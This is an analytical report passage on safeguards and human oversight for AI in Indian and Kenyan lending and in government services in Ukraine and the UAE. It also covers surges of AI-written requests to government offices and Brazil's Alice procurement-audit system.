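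Controls from banking therefore work better for payments and for changes to registers that keep old entries than for messages and refusals. An office can sometimes keep messages and refusals reversible by delaying them. If an agent writes 500 letters overnight, the office can hold them until ten the next morning while a clerk compares the number with a normal day's and reads 20 chosen at random. If the clerk finds a serious error, she can cancel the whole batch before anyone receives a letter.

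If 10% of the letters are wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one, but if only 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. The delay therefore works well against a fault that affects a large share of cases, but if only five letters in 500 are wrong, they will usually go out.

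## AI safeguards in Indian and Kenyan banks

A lender needs safeguards on an AI model itself to find out whether the model is refusing loans to people who would have repaid them. Reconciliation and transaction limits can stop a bank from paying out money by mistake, but they don't detect these refusals. In 2025 the central banks of India and Kenya each asked lenders which safeguards they had on their AI models. Most Indian respondents used models far simpler than AI agents, so their answers mainly show how well institutions oversee those simpler models.

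### Which Indian institutions use AI

The Indian results appear in the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. The bank had asked a committee of eight to propose a framework for AI in finance, and the committee drew on two surveys. Between February and May 2025, the bank's Department of Supervision asked 612 institutions a short set of questions. These included banks, non-bank lenders and companies that buy bad loans. Together, the 612 institutions held nearly 90% of the sector's assets. The bank's FinTech Department studied 76 institutions in more depth and then interviewed the technology or digital chiefs of 55 of them.

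Of the 612 institutions, 127 (21%) were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks (Tier 1) reported any AI, and fewer than 10% of those in Tiers 2 and 3 did. Among 171 non-bank lenders, 27% used it in some way. Adoption was higher among the larger public and private banks. The institutions outside the survey are probably small on average, so the share for the whole sector may be below 21%.

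Most respondents relied on fixed rules or moderately complex machine learning. They preferred simple models because these were easier to install, control and explain. They listed 583 AI applications in use or development. Customer support was the most common use (15.6%), followed by credit underwriting, or deciding whether to lend and on what terms (13.7%). Two-thirds of the 76 institutions were exploring generative AI, but mostly through small experiments such as chatbots for their own staff.

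### Seven safeguards and their rates

The rates below are shares of the 127 institutions. Only 28% kept a human in the loop, for example by having a loan officer approve each refusal before the applicant hears about it. The survey counted institutions, not decisions, so the 28% would presumably include a bank whose staff approved loans but never looked at what its chatbot told customers.

An audit log matters most when a customer complains months later, because staff then need to know what data the model used and which version was running. Only 18% of institutions kept one. At least 54% had neither a log nor a human in the loop, and the share is higher if any institution had both.

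Interpretation tools estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's result. One of them, SHAP, takes the difference between an applicant's result and the model's average result and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 12% risk of default and gives a farmer 30%. SHAP might attribute 10 points of the difference to missed payments and 11 to irregular income, and subtract 3 for savings. A loan officer would then know to check the missed payments. If they belong to another person with a similar name, refusing the loan because of them would be a mistake, even though SHAP explained the model's result accurately. Only 15% of the institutions used such tools, although a lender whose model is a short list of written rules may not need one.

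Drift happens when new cases stop resembling the data a model learned from. For example, a model built on salaried borrowers may misjudge farmers, and a drought may change which farmers can repay. The model keeps producing scores without any error message. Twenty-one percent of institutions monitored for drift. More (37%) periodically retrained their models, so some retrained without measuring whether the model had drifted.

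Real-time performance monitoring means tracking a model's results as it produces them, so that staff can react within minutes or hours. A lender won't know for months whether a new borrower will repay, so it has to watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden fall in approvals. Only 14% did any real-time monitoring.

Regular audits were also at 14%. An auditor, ideally someone who did not help build the model, examines its data, logic and decisions. Bias checks compare results across groups, for instance to see whether a model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. They were the most common of the seven safeguards, at 35%, but institutions ran them only during development. A model that passed before launch could become unfair once different people started applying, and these institutions had no later check to reveal it.

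### What the Indian rates leave open

The 127 institutions include some that were still developing AI, and a model that isn't running yet has no decisions to log. If 37 of them had no AI in use, the roughly 23 with audit logs would be about 26% of the remaining 90, which is still low but noticeably better than 18% of all 127.

The survey can't show whether small institutions had the weakest safeguards, because most of them had no AI to safeguard and the Reserve Bank of India does not break down the seven rates by institution size. The few small institutions that did use AI may also have been unusually capable.

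About a third of respondents, mainly large public and private banks, had some kind of board-level framework for overseeing AI. A quarter had a formal process for dealing with AI failures. But a board can approve a framework without anyone checking more decisions, so these figures are weak evidence of what reviewers do each day.

If many of the 127 institutions were large banks with audit and risk departments, a shortage of staff can't fully explain why only 14% audited their AI regularly. Some institutions said they were at an early stage and had added AI to their existing risk procedures. This explanation is reasonable for a tool that sorts emails but less convincing for credit underwriting, which the committee classes as high risk.

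The institutions were also answering their own supervisor, which gave them a reason to overstate their safeguards. The true rates could be even lower.

### Kenya's lenders

The Central Bank of Kenya sent out its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* in March 2025, asking about the situation at the end of 2024. The survey covered 125 institutions: 37 commercial banks, 1 mortgage company, 14 microfinance banks, 3 credit reference bureaus and 70 digital credit providers (lenders such as Tala that typically work through phone apps).

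Half of the surveyed institutions had adopted AI, including 66% of commercial banks, 57% of microfinance banks, 43% of digital lenders and none of the credit bureaus. That is about 63 institutions: 25 banks (counting the mortgage company as a bank), 8 microfinance banks and 30 digital lenders. Most of the survey's percentages for safeguards are shares of these 63.

Credit risk assessment was the most common use, at 65% of adopters. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* gives rates of 80% for digital lenders, 75% for microfinance banks and 45% for commercial banks. The 80% seems to refer to the 30 digital lenders that had adopted AI, since only 43% of digital lenders used it at all. That would be about 24 lenders, or roughly a third of all digital lenders in the survey.

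Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* gives another widely reported figure, that 67% of lenders were at an early stage, and links it to an inability to explain their models. This figure has a different denominator, all 125 respondents, and combines the 54% who were only starting to discuss or explore AI with the 13% who were running pilots. The scale measures how widely an institution uses AI, and whether it could explain its models was a separate question.

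The same scale casts doubt on the adoption rate. Although 50% of respondents said that they had adopted AI, only 24% said that they used it in at least one regular workflow, so about half of the adopters must have been exploring or testing it. As in India, some of the institutions without safeguards may have been using little AI.

### Skills, explanation and human review in Kenya

Among adopters, 52% named the limited number of AI-skilled staff as a risk, and 46% named a shortage of skills as a challenge in adopting AI. Commercial banks reported the shortage more often (52%) than digital lenders (47%) or microfinance banks (25%). Small lenders may report it less often because they attempt less with AI, or because they buy a finished product and don't know which skills they lack, so they aren't necessarily better staffed.

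In the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Sector Innovation Survey 2025*, innovation teams at banks and microfinance banks averaged 5% of staff, down from 25% a year earlier. Part of this large fall probably comes from how institutions counted team members, since most used teams drawn from several departments. Innovation teams also build and launch products, so neither figure measures how many people check AI decisions.

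Unlike the Indian survey, the Kenyan one reports safeguards by type of lender.

| Share of AI users with | Commercial banks | Microfinance banks | Digital lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI policy | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| Measures to make models explainable | 56% | 75% | 50% |
| Mechanisms for auditing models | 60% | 38% | 57% |
| Monitoring of performance and accuracy | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Measures against bias | 68% | 50% | 60% |

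No type of lender is consistently ahead on safeguards, so the table gives no clear sign that smaller lenders had weaker ones. However, it could easily miss a real difference. Only about eight microfinance banks used AI, so a single bank changes their percentages by more than 12 points. Type is also a poor guide to size, because a digital lender may have few employees but very many customers.

The Central Bank of Kenya reports that 70% of institutions had "access to training and human oversight", but it gives no separate figure for human oversight. A lender that had only sent its staff on a course could have been counted, even if nobody reviewed its AI decisions. Some lenders also used human review to explain models, audit them, reduce bias or monitor performance, and some let customers appeal an AI decision to a person. The central bank doesn't report how many lenders did any of these things.

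The survey also gives conflicting figures for the share of microfinance banks that used outside AI providers, with 12% in the text but 63% in the chart. The 12% is probably the share of institutions with outside providers that were microfinance banks. If the chart is right, microfinance banks were more likely to use outside providers than commercial banks (40%) or digital lenders (30%), so they may have had less access to the inner workings of their models.

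### Comparing the two countries

Kenya's rates look much higher than India's, but the questions were different.

| Subject | India, 127 using or developing AI | Kenya, about 63 that had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 28% relied on a human in the loop | No separate rate |
| Records | 18% kept audit logs | 56% had some mechanism for auditing models, such as logs or documentation |
| Explanation | 15% used interpretation tools | 56% had some measure, such as a simple model or human review |
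| Performance | 14% monitored it in real time | About 65% monitored it in some way, including quarterly |
| Bias | 35% checked during development | 62% took some measure against it |

Kenya's 65% figure for performance is calculated from the rates for each type of lender. A lender that documents its model carefully but keeps no record of individual decisions would count towards Kenya's 56% for auditing but not India's 18% for logs. Kenyan lenders may have had better safeguards, but the difference in wording could account for most of the gap.

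The narrower Indian questions are more useful for judging oversight than a question about "mechanisms to address auditability", which could mean many different things. When a customer disputes a refusal, someone can check whether an audit log contains the decision. A future survey could ask each lender how many AI decisions it made last month, how many a person checked and how many that person changed.

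### Deciding not to use AI

Institutions with low capacity in these surveys most often responded by not adopting AI. The Reserve Bank of India attributes the gap in adoption between large and small institutions mainly to limited capacity, a weak business case and the cost of infrastructure. Kenyan institutions without AI gave high costs and a lack of skills as their main reasons.

Holding off on AI is sensible, even if many of the institutions never thought of it as a safeguard. A co-operative bank that can't check a model's decisions avoids the problem by not buying the model. It can still adopt AI later, when products are cheaper and other banks have found some of the faults. Heeks's advice to limit how much a project changes at once also supports waiting.

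Abstaining doesn't make lending fair, because loan officers also make mistakes and some take bribes. People without a credit history may also miss out on loans. Sanjay Malhotra, the Reserve Bank's governor, said in August 2026 that AI could speed up financial inclusion (IANS, 2026). A model that uses utility bills or phone records might approve a street vendor whom a conventional check would reject. The two surveys didn't measure whether such models help more people than they harm.

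Institutions can also start using AI without deciding to. A supplier may add it to software that a bank already has, or a clerk may paste a customer's file into a public chatbot to get a summary. The Indian committee wants internal policies to cover staff use of such general tools. A bank that reports using no AI still needs a short rule about what its employees may do with these tools.

Using AI for only some tasks is often the better choice. Indian institutions experimented with generative AI for their own staff but were reluctant to use it in financial services for customers, because of sensitive data, possible bias and results they couldn't explain. A small lender could similarly let an agent draft meeting notes but not use it for loan decisions. Staff would notice most errors in the notes, and a bad set of notes does much less harm than a bad loan decision.

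### The Indian committee's proposals for small institutions

The committee thought that if only large banks used AI, small banks and new lenders could fall behind and financial inclusion could slow. Several of its 26 recommendations would make AI cheaper or easier for small institutions to use. Its published lists of organisations consulted include two small finance banks but no co-operative bank, so the institutions least likely to adopt AI seem to have had little say.

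One proposal is for small institutions to rent shared computing power, paying only for what they use, through the Reserve Bank, a rural development bank or the co-operatives' own umbrella bodies. The committee suggested an initial fund of 50 billion rupees (about $600 million) to provide shared data and computing and to support innovation. This would narrow the gaps in technology and money but would not supply reviewers, and cheaper computing could increase the number of decisions that need them.

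Other proposals address skills. Industry bodies would write a template AI policy for small institutions to adapt and maintain a voluntary toolkit for testing models' accuracy, fairness and transparency. Boards would have two to three years to acquire expertise in AI, and training would extend to small institutions and rural branches. This training would help reviewers recognise errors but would not give them more time for reviews.

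Incident reporting could help small lenders more than large ones. Under the committee's proposal, a lender would tell regulators what went wrong, where and how, and how it responded. It would have to compensate customers but would not face a penalty merely for reporting if it disclosed everything and fixed the problem promptly. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 10,000. A lender making 500 AI decisions a month would see it about once every 20 months and might dismiss it as a one-off. Two hundred such lenders would together see it about ten times a month, and a regulator reading their reports could spot the pattern. But a lender can only report failures it notices, and few of the institutions surveyed kept logs or monitored their models closely.

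The committee also proposed that compliance duties vary with risk. For AI-based loans to underserved people, such as loans under 100,000 rupees (about $1,200), regulators would reduce these duties as far as possible while keeping basic protections. The relief depends on the loan and its purpose, so a large bank could benefit as much as a co-operative.

Supervisors would also be lenient about a first failure if the lender had followed safeguards such as independent audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This could favour large banks, which can more easily pay for audits. The committee also wanted red teaming at least twice a year for medium-risk systems, such as customer chatbots. That requirement alone could lead a bank with one IT employee to do without a chatbot.

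The committee was stricter about autonomous AI, classing systems that make financial decisions or move customers' money as high risk. Lenders would have to define which tasks an agent may do alone and have people oversee medium-risk and high-risk tasks. They would remain liable for whatever the agent did. The committee also suggested that people check a sample of AI decisions, such as 1%, to catch gradual declines in quality.

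### What the central banks have done since

In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published draft principles for managing model risk that also applied to co-operative banks, according to Jha (2026) in *RBI Proposes AI and Model Risk Management Norms for Co-op Banks*. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the draft would require banks to be able to shut down any AI model immediately.

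The Reserve Bank of India issued guidance on model risk on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* says it covers urban and rural co-operative banks and non-bank lenders in every size category. Institutions should sort their models into risk tiers, review the tiers at least once a year and have the board's risk committee approve high-risk models. They remain accountable for models they buy, and should have them independently validated even if the vendor has already supplied a validation.

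People must be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model. Institutions should also review its decisions for anomalies and address automation bias and decision fatigue. These safeguards go further than requiring a human signature, but a small bank with few reviewers may struggle to comply.

The tiers depend on a model's complexity, importance and possible effects on customers and the institution. A small lender with one simple model should therefore have less to do than a large bank with fifty. But EconoTimes mentions no separate relief for small lenders or small loans, and no shared computing or incident-reporting scheme. The Reserve Bank said further AI requirements might follow but gave no date.

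The Reserve Bank of India has also proposed rules on data. A draft from July 2026 would require a board-level data committee and a single authoritative source for each item of data (ANI, *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs*, 2026). The draft also covers co-operative banks (Indian Cooperative, *RBI draft puts Co-op Banks' Data Governance under Board Oversight*, 2026). Better records would help reviewers, but another board committee is a heavy demand on a bank with only a handful of managers.

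Kenya has moved more slowly, although 93% of the institutions its central bank surveyed wanted guidance on AI. The bank said in its survey report that it had started work on the guidance. At the launch of an AI hackathon in November 2025, its director of bank supervision, Matu Mugo, said the bank wanted to encourage new technology without exposing Kenyans to unnecessary risks, according to Business Today Kenya's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*. It is unclear whether the guidance has since come into force.

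### Lighter duties and equal harm

The main argument for lighter duties on small lenders is that many compliance costs are the same for small and large lenders. Suppose it costs 2 million rupees a year to validate and audit a credit model. A bank that makes 100,000 loans a year pays 20 rupees per loan, but a co-operative that makes 2,000 pays 1,000 rupees, or 2% of a 50,000-rupee loan. The co-operative would have to raise its prices, absorb the cost or do without the model. A small lender's failure is also less likely to threaten the financial system.

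However, when a small co-operative wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person is no better off than if a national bank had refused, and may have fewer other lenders to try. A loan below 100,000 rupees may seem minor to a regulator, but a shopkeeper may be unable to buy stock without it. CIO Africa's *The AI Governance Kenya Needs For Fair Credit Access*, an opinion piece on the Kenyan survey, warns that policy ambitions exceed what institutions are ready for.

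The Kenyan figures strengthen this objection. Among institutions using AI, digital lenders and microfinance banks were much more likely than commercial banks to use it for credit risk. Exempting all lenders outside the main banks would therefore remove duties where AI most often helps decide who gets a loan.

Small lenders can also cause large harm together. If 50 co-operatives use the same vendor's model, one fault could affect as many people as a fault at a big bank, while each co-operative sees only a few odd cases. The Indian committee worried about many institutions relying on similar models and proposed a national register of AI use that could reveal such reliance.

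The two sides are easier to reconcile if regulators separate administrative duties from customer protections. A small lender could use a standard policy, send shorter reports and do without a special committee. Its customers would still need to know why it refused them, be able to correct a wrong record and reach a person who can change the decision. These protections also take staff time, but the amount depends mostly on the number of customers, so a small lender should need less.

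Small lenders could also share the expensive technical work. One independent team could test a vendor's model for all 50 co-operatives. If the work cost 2 million rupees, each would pay 40,000. Each co-operative would still have to check some of the model's decisions against what it knows about its own borrowers, because a model that works well for shopkeepers in one town may work poorly for farmers in another.

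## AI agents in government services

Most of the Indian lenders used models far simpler than AI agents, but Ukraine's government has offered the public an agent since September 2025. Citizens can also use AI to write applications, complaints and appeals that officials then have to answer.

### What Diia.AI does

Diia is Ukraine's app and web portal for government services. Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister, writes in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services* that the app has more than 24 million users. The country's chief AI officer told Euronews (2026) that the need to keep essential services running during the war had sped up AI adoption.

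Diia.AI lets people ask for a service in ordinary language instead of searching through menus. It started on the portal with one service, the income certificate, and came to the app in May 2026 with three more services.

| Service | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Income certificate (portal) | Orders it, delivers it to the user's account and sends an email | Asks for it |
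| Adult's residence certificate (app) | Generates it within minutes | Asks for it |
| Child's residence certificate (app) | Generates it | Asks for it, as the parent |
| Traffic fine (app) | Sends a notice of the fine and a payment link | Decides whether to pay, and pays |

*Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes the app services, and *Diia.AI* (2026), Ukraine's entry in an international policy database, describes the portal. Neither mentions an official who approves a certificate before the user receives it. The only approval they describe is the user's decision to pay a fine.

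Users can check some of this work well. A woman who requests a residence certificate knows her address and will notice if it is wrong. She has less reason to complain if her income certificate understates her income and qualifies her for a benefit, just as the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia's customers had little reason to report an error that gave them extra cash.

The design also limits what can go wrong. Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini model, but the ministry says in *A global case study from Google* (2026) that a gateway keeps raw personal data from reaching the model. Presumably the model works out which service the user wants, and ordinary software fills in the certificate from a government register. If so, the model might request the wrong certificate but would be very unlikely to put a made-up income on it. The certificate would still repeat any mistake in the register.

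Starting with a few simple services was also cautious. According to the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), 20 services account for 70% of requests in Diia, so the team planned to begin with the ten most popular. Heeks similarly recommended designs that staff can introduce one function at a time.

### Usage figures without an error rate

The ministry has released many figures on use, but they are hard to reconcile. In May 2026, acting minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over 6 million requests, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) cites a June ministry update that gives 2 million messages from more than 350,000 people. Someone may have confused the number of people with the number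 of certificates.

Many people try Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant without getting a document from it. Soon after its launch in September 2025, it had more than 35,000 users but had produced just over 1,000 certificates, according to dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*.

The ministry counted 3 million users for the app in the first month. In November 2026, minister Oksana Ferchuk wrote in a column for RBC-Ukraine (2026) that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people. If both figures are running totals, most of these people first used it in that first month. "Helped" could include anyone who asked a question.

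Users can press like or dislike on an answer or leave a comment for the developers, according to the ministry's *Just say your request* (2026). This feedback may improve later answers, but it doesn't correct a certificate already given to a bank. Users also can't report errors they don't notice.

*Million in a Week* (razomua.media, 2026) reports that the ministry publishes neither an error rate nor a way to appeal the agent's actions, and asks who checks the agent's accuracy and how. Staff could make a first estimate of the error rate with little effort by comparing 200 randomly chosen certificates with the registers and with what users had requested. If they found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

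Bornyakov said that a very large part of the 6 million requests were attempts to break the assistant, and that the team had to install extra protection. A public agent therefore needs security staff as well as reviewers. Ukraine had help from Google and from projects funded by Britain and Switzerland, support that a district office in a poorer country may not get. Such help may also end when the project does, a risk Ferede identified for government systems in Ethiopia.

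The planned services will be harder to oversee. Internetua (2026) reports that the ministry wants Diia to use register data to suggest programmes and payments that a person qualifies for, and aims to launch the first such service by the end of 2026. If the system misses an eligible person, that person may never find out. Bornyakov has also described people making spoken requests to sell a car or change a licence. Transferring a car by mistake affects two people and is harder to correct than issuing a wrong certificate. The ministry's April 2026 recommendations on AI assistants and agents cover levels of autonomy and human oversight, so it has at least considered how the risks grow as agents do more.

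### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has far more money per resident than Ukraine and a much more ambitious plan. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UAE cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* reports that the systems are meant to carry out decisions in real time without human intervention. But News On AIR (2026) says "minimal human intervention", which would allow some human review.

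The cabinet has since approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Few poorer countries could afford training on that scale. But the UAE will also assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI. A manager whose score depends on speed has a reason to discourage a reviewer from stopping an agent. In Heeks's terms, this would be a gap in objectives and values that more money would not close.

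The target is also vague. If a few services account for most requests, as in Ukraine, moving half of a government's services to agents could affect a small share of its work or nearly all of it.

### Counting surges in requests

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies what happens when AI makes it easier for the public to send requests. It defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service.

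They searched 12 countries for 13 kinds of service, including benefits, tax and courts. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. A manual check left 2,210, and the model gathered evidence on each in up to five rounds. Schmitz then made the final decision on every case. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

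Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. Officials who read the letters are well placed to notice a change in style, but an office with a backlog may also find it convenient to blame AI. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore don't claim to show that AI caused the surges or to measure how common they are.

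The study argues that any other explanation would require many separate officials to have made the same mistake. This is fairly persuasive for the cases as a group, but the officials' judgements aren't fully independent because they have all heard the same news about AI. The study could also have missed many surges, because an official may recognise a chatbot's writing in a long complaint but not in a form with short fields.

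In 87% of cases, people used AI to write the text and handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents, so most of their evidence concerns systems that took no action. Agents that can also submit forms and follow up on them would save people more effort, so the surges could grow.

Requests became more complex in 76 of the cases and more numerous in 50, and 42 cases had both. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. Schmitz and colleagues found mostly moderate effects, such as overworked staff and calls for more money.

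### Which services are at risk

Their risk matrix has 13 factors. The first five concern how likely a surge in requests is: what agents can do, who can use them, how easily agents can work with the service, how much effort a request used to take, and how much the applicant could gain. The other eight concern how much harm a surge would do, including how much spare capacity the office has and whether the law requires it to answer every request.

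The table applies some of these factors to two services. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from the study.

| Factor | Income certificate | Appeal against a refused benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort before AI | Low, so few people were put off | High, so many people with a case never appealed |
| Gain from a further request | Little, since a second copy is no use | Possibly months of income |
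| Staff time per request | Almost none if software issues it | Hours, and more if the letter is long |
| Duty to respond | Yes, but software can do it | Yes, and usually with reasons |

The appeal is much more exposed. Schmitz and colleagues likewise think the near-term risk is highest for services that are valuable to the applicant but used to be hard to request. They drew the factors largely from theory and earlier surges and did not place their 84 cases in the matrix, so its predictive accuracy is unknown. Like Heeks's seven dimensions, it is useful as a checklist.

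### Why fees work and whom they exclude

People tend to send a request when they expect to gain more from it than they spend in money and effort. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of winning $100 on appeal, so the appeal is worth $20 to him on average. He would pay $30 to avoid the effort of writing it himself, so he doesn't appeal. If a chatbot reduces that effort to the equivalent of $5, he appeals. If the office then charges a $20 fee, the total rises to $25 and he doesn't appeal.

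The same fee also stops a widow who has an 80% chance of winning but doesn't have $20. Her appeal is worth $80 on average, and appeals exist for people like her. The fee deters people with weak cases, but it also excludes people who can't pay. Requiring people to appear in person similarly excludes those who live far away or can't miss a day's work.

Governments choose friction because they can introduce it quickly, and they had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. For example, Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges. They did not measure how well the new measures worked, so they base this mainly on earlier surges. Fees are illegal for welfare applications in many places, and they don't make long submissions, such as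 a 4,000-page letter, any shorter.

Redesigning the service avoids much of the trade-off. A short form with fixed fields is quicker to read than a letter, and a reliable digital identity lets an office limit each person to one open request. But large redesigns can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to find their most exposed services and settle the legal questions before a surge begins.

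### Would poorer countries see the same surges?

For their search, Schmitz and colleagues chose 12 countries where governments commonly report on administrative matters. Six are in Europe, three are in Asia (Japan, South Korea and Singapore), and the others are the United States, Australia and Brazil. Brazil is the only one that isn't a high-income country, and none is in Africa or South Asia. In one of the Brazilian cases, people used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits.

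A surge in requests can happen only if they are easy to submit and enough people have access to AI. An office that accepts only paper applications in person is at less risk, though its queues are long. Chatbots may also write poorly in a language that has little text online. But not everyone needs their own chatbot. Kerala's Akshaya centres submit applications for large numbers of families, and if staff at such centres began drafting appeals with AI, a whole district could start sending more appeals.

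Surges of AI-assisted requests may be less likely in many poorer countries, but even a small one could do more damage where an office already has a backlog. Kerala's ration card office, for example, had a huge backlog long before chatbots could write applications. No one appears to have measured AI-assisted requests in such an office.

### When both arrive at the same office

In a small office, the clerk who checks an agent's decisions may also be the one who answers complaints. The two reviewers from earlier can check 72 cases a day if they do nothing else. If they also have to answer 24 complaint letters a day, at ten minutes each, the letters take four of their 12 working hours and leave time to check 48 cases.

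Then citizens start using chatbots, and the number of letters rises by half to 36. Each letter is longer and now takes 15 minutes. Together they take nine hours, which leaves time to check only 18 cases, a drop of more than 60%.

In practice, oversight could be cut further. A letter usually has a deadline and a person waiting for the reply, whereas nobody outside the office notices if a clerk approves an agent's decision without reading it. Unread decisions contain more errors, and some of the people affected write in to complain, so an office that adopts an agent to deal with a backlog could end up with less oversight and more letters to answer.

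The office could also use AI to process the letters. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, mostly for a single step such as summarising opinions in public comments. This saves time, but a clerk who sees only a summary of a complaint may miss the detail that would have revealed the agent's mistake. A person should probably read the full text of any letter that disputes an automated decision.

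This combined effect is an inference. Schmitz and colleagues studied demand but didn't measure whether officials checked AI outputs less carefully during a surge. Diia.AI's published figures don't show this either.

### What development bodies say about capacity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a working group of officials on agents in government. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the group writes that agents could bring real value, but their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them. These are the group's views, not the OECD's official position.

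Governments in 35 of the 36 OECD countries surveyed use AI in at least one area, and 30 have an institution responsible for governing it, but skills, data governance and organisational capacity remain uneven, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Given these gaps in rich countries, poorer ones are unlikely to be better prepared.

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, is more openly ambivalent. In *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), it says that most governments lack the institutional, legal and technical capacity to manage the risks of agents on a large scale. But it also warns that governments that wait will fall further behind, and that others may set the technical standards without them. The point about standards is reasonable, though a government can help write standards without running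 an agent. The IDB does not estimate how much harm delay would cause.

One of its examples is an agent that handles business licence renewals and passes on only the cases that need human judgement. This would save reviewers a lot of work, as long as the agent recognises those cases. In Telangana, Samagra Vedika matched Bismillah Bee's husband to another man's car, and a system that treats such a match as certain would not pass the case on. Reviewers would also need to see a random sample of the cases the agent classed as routine.

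In *Reforming the development sector for agentic AI (and whatever comes next)*, a column published by the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), Sinanoglu (2026) argues that donors and aid organisations have too few skilled people. Sinanoglu considers data an even deeper constraint, since agents will produce misleading results where local records and languages are missing. Sinanoglu wants Germany's development ministry to host a shared team of engineers and practitioners that would test tools and set standards, including a compulsory audit trail for every agent and an assessment of the data before any project.

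A shared team makes sense for the same reason that 50 co-operative banks might share one test of a vendor's model. The team can find general faults and check that logging works, but it can't read each office's logs, so someone in the office still has to.

All three are expert judgements, and none comes with a measured comparison of well-staffed and poorly staffed offices that use agents.

### The case that agents relieve offices

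The same shortage of staff can also be an argument for using agents. When an office can't keep up with its work, people already suffer from delays and hurried decisions, and an agent could free officials to handle the difficult cases. The OECD makes this point in *Building an AI-ready public workforce* but also warns that governments lack the necessary skills. Luukas Ilves, who co-founded an initiative to promote the "agentic state" and has advised Ukraine's government, goes further and calls inaction the main risk, according to kv.com.ua (2026).

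The best evidence comes from Diia's support service, where a separate AI assistant answers questions. It has handled more than a million enquiries, about 90% of them without an operator, according to razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests*. The ministry had aimed for 50%. Some former operators now train the assistant and check its answers.

If each of those 900,000 enquiries would have taken an operator five minutes, the assistant saved 75,000 hours. Reading a random 2% of its answers at three minutes each would take 900 hours. The time saved could easily cover this checking, provided that managers set some of it aside.

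The 90% figure comes from the ministry and doesn't show how many answers were correct. An enquiry can also end because the person gave up. The million enquiries came from almost 900,000 people, so most people asked only once. This is mildly encouraging, but they may have gone elsewhere for help.

Answering questions is also easier to hand over to AI than making decisions. Razomua.media reports that AI has cut the ministry's legal checks of draft rules from several weeks to 72 hours, but lawyers still do the checking. How much AI helps also depends on where the delays are. An assistant that answered every question about ration cards would have done little for Kerala, where families were waiting for an office to decide.

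The evidence that agents bring relief is therefore limited to volume and speed, while the evidence for caution comes mostly from older systems and expert opinion. Ilves himself expects even the leading countries to wait several years for visible results across government. The ministry could provide better evidence sooner by publishing how often people contact it again about the same problem, how many certificates it has to correct, and how many hours its former operators now spend checking answers.

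## Brazil's procurement alerts

Auditors in Brazil have worked for years with a system that produces more warnings than they can check. The Comptroller General's office (CGU), which audits federal agencies from inside the executive branch, created the system in 2014. It is called Alice, a Portuguese acronym for an analyser of tenders, contracts and notices, and it reads public tenders and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. Alice sends emails and opens audit tasks by itself, but it can't stop a purchase. An auditor has to confirm the problem, and the buying agency usually has to fix it.

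The CGU lost staff as federal purchases grew. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022), in *Alice*, report that its workforce fell from 2,884 in January 2012 to 2,060 in December 2020. In nominal terms, federal purchases rose from R$72 billion in 2012 to R$119 billion in 2021.

### From a tender notice to an auditor's decision

Suppose a federal hospital publishes a notice to buy scanners for R$40 million and requires every bidder to have a letter from the manufacturer. The hospital may have a good reason for the requirement, or it may want to exclude everyone except a favoured supplier.

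Alice collects notices from the government's purchasing portal and analyses about 500 tenders a day. *ALICE*, a more recent CGU description by Borges, Belga and colleagues, lists 37 automated tests of three kinds. Text tests search the documents for suspicious wording. A test for manufacturers' letters would also need to read the surrounding text, because a notice might mention such a letter only to say that bidders don't need one. Database tests check suppliers against official records, such as the register of banned companies. A price test compares the items' prices with what the government has paid before, allowing for quantity, location and unit.

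Alice then emails its results to auditors and the purchasing agency. If the purchase also meets preset criteria for value, seriousness and importance, Alice opens an audit task. The auditor reads the hospital's notice, decides whether the letter is justified, and confirms or rejects the alert.

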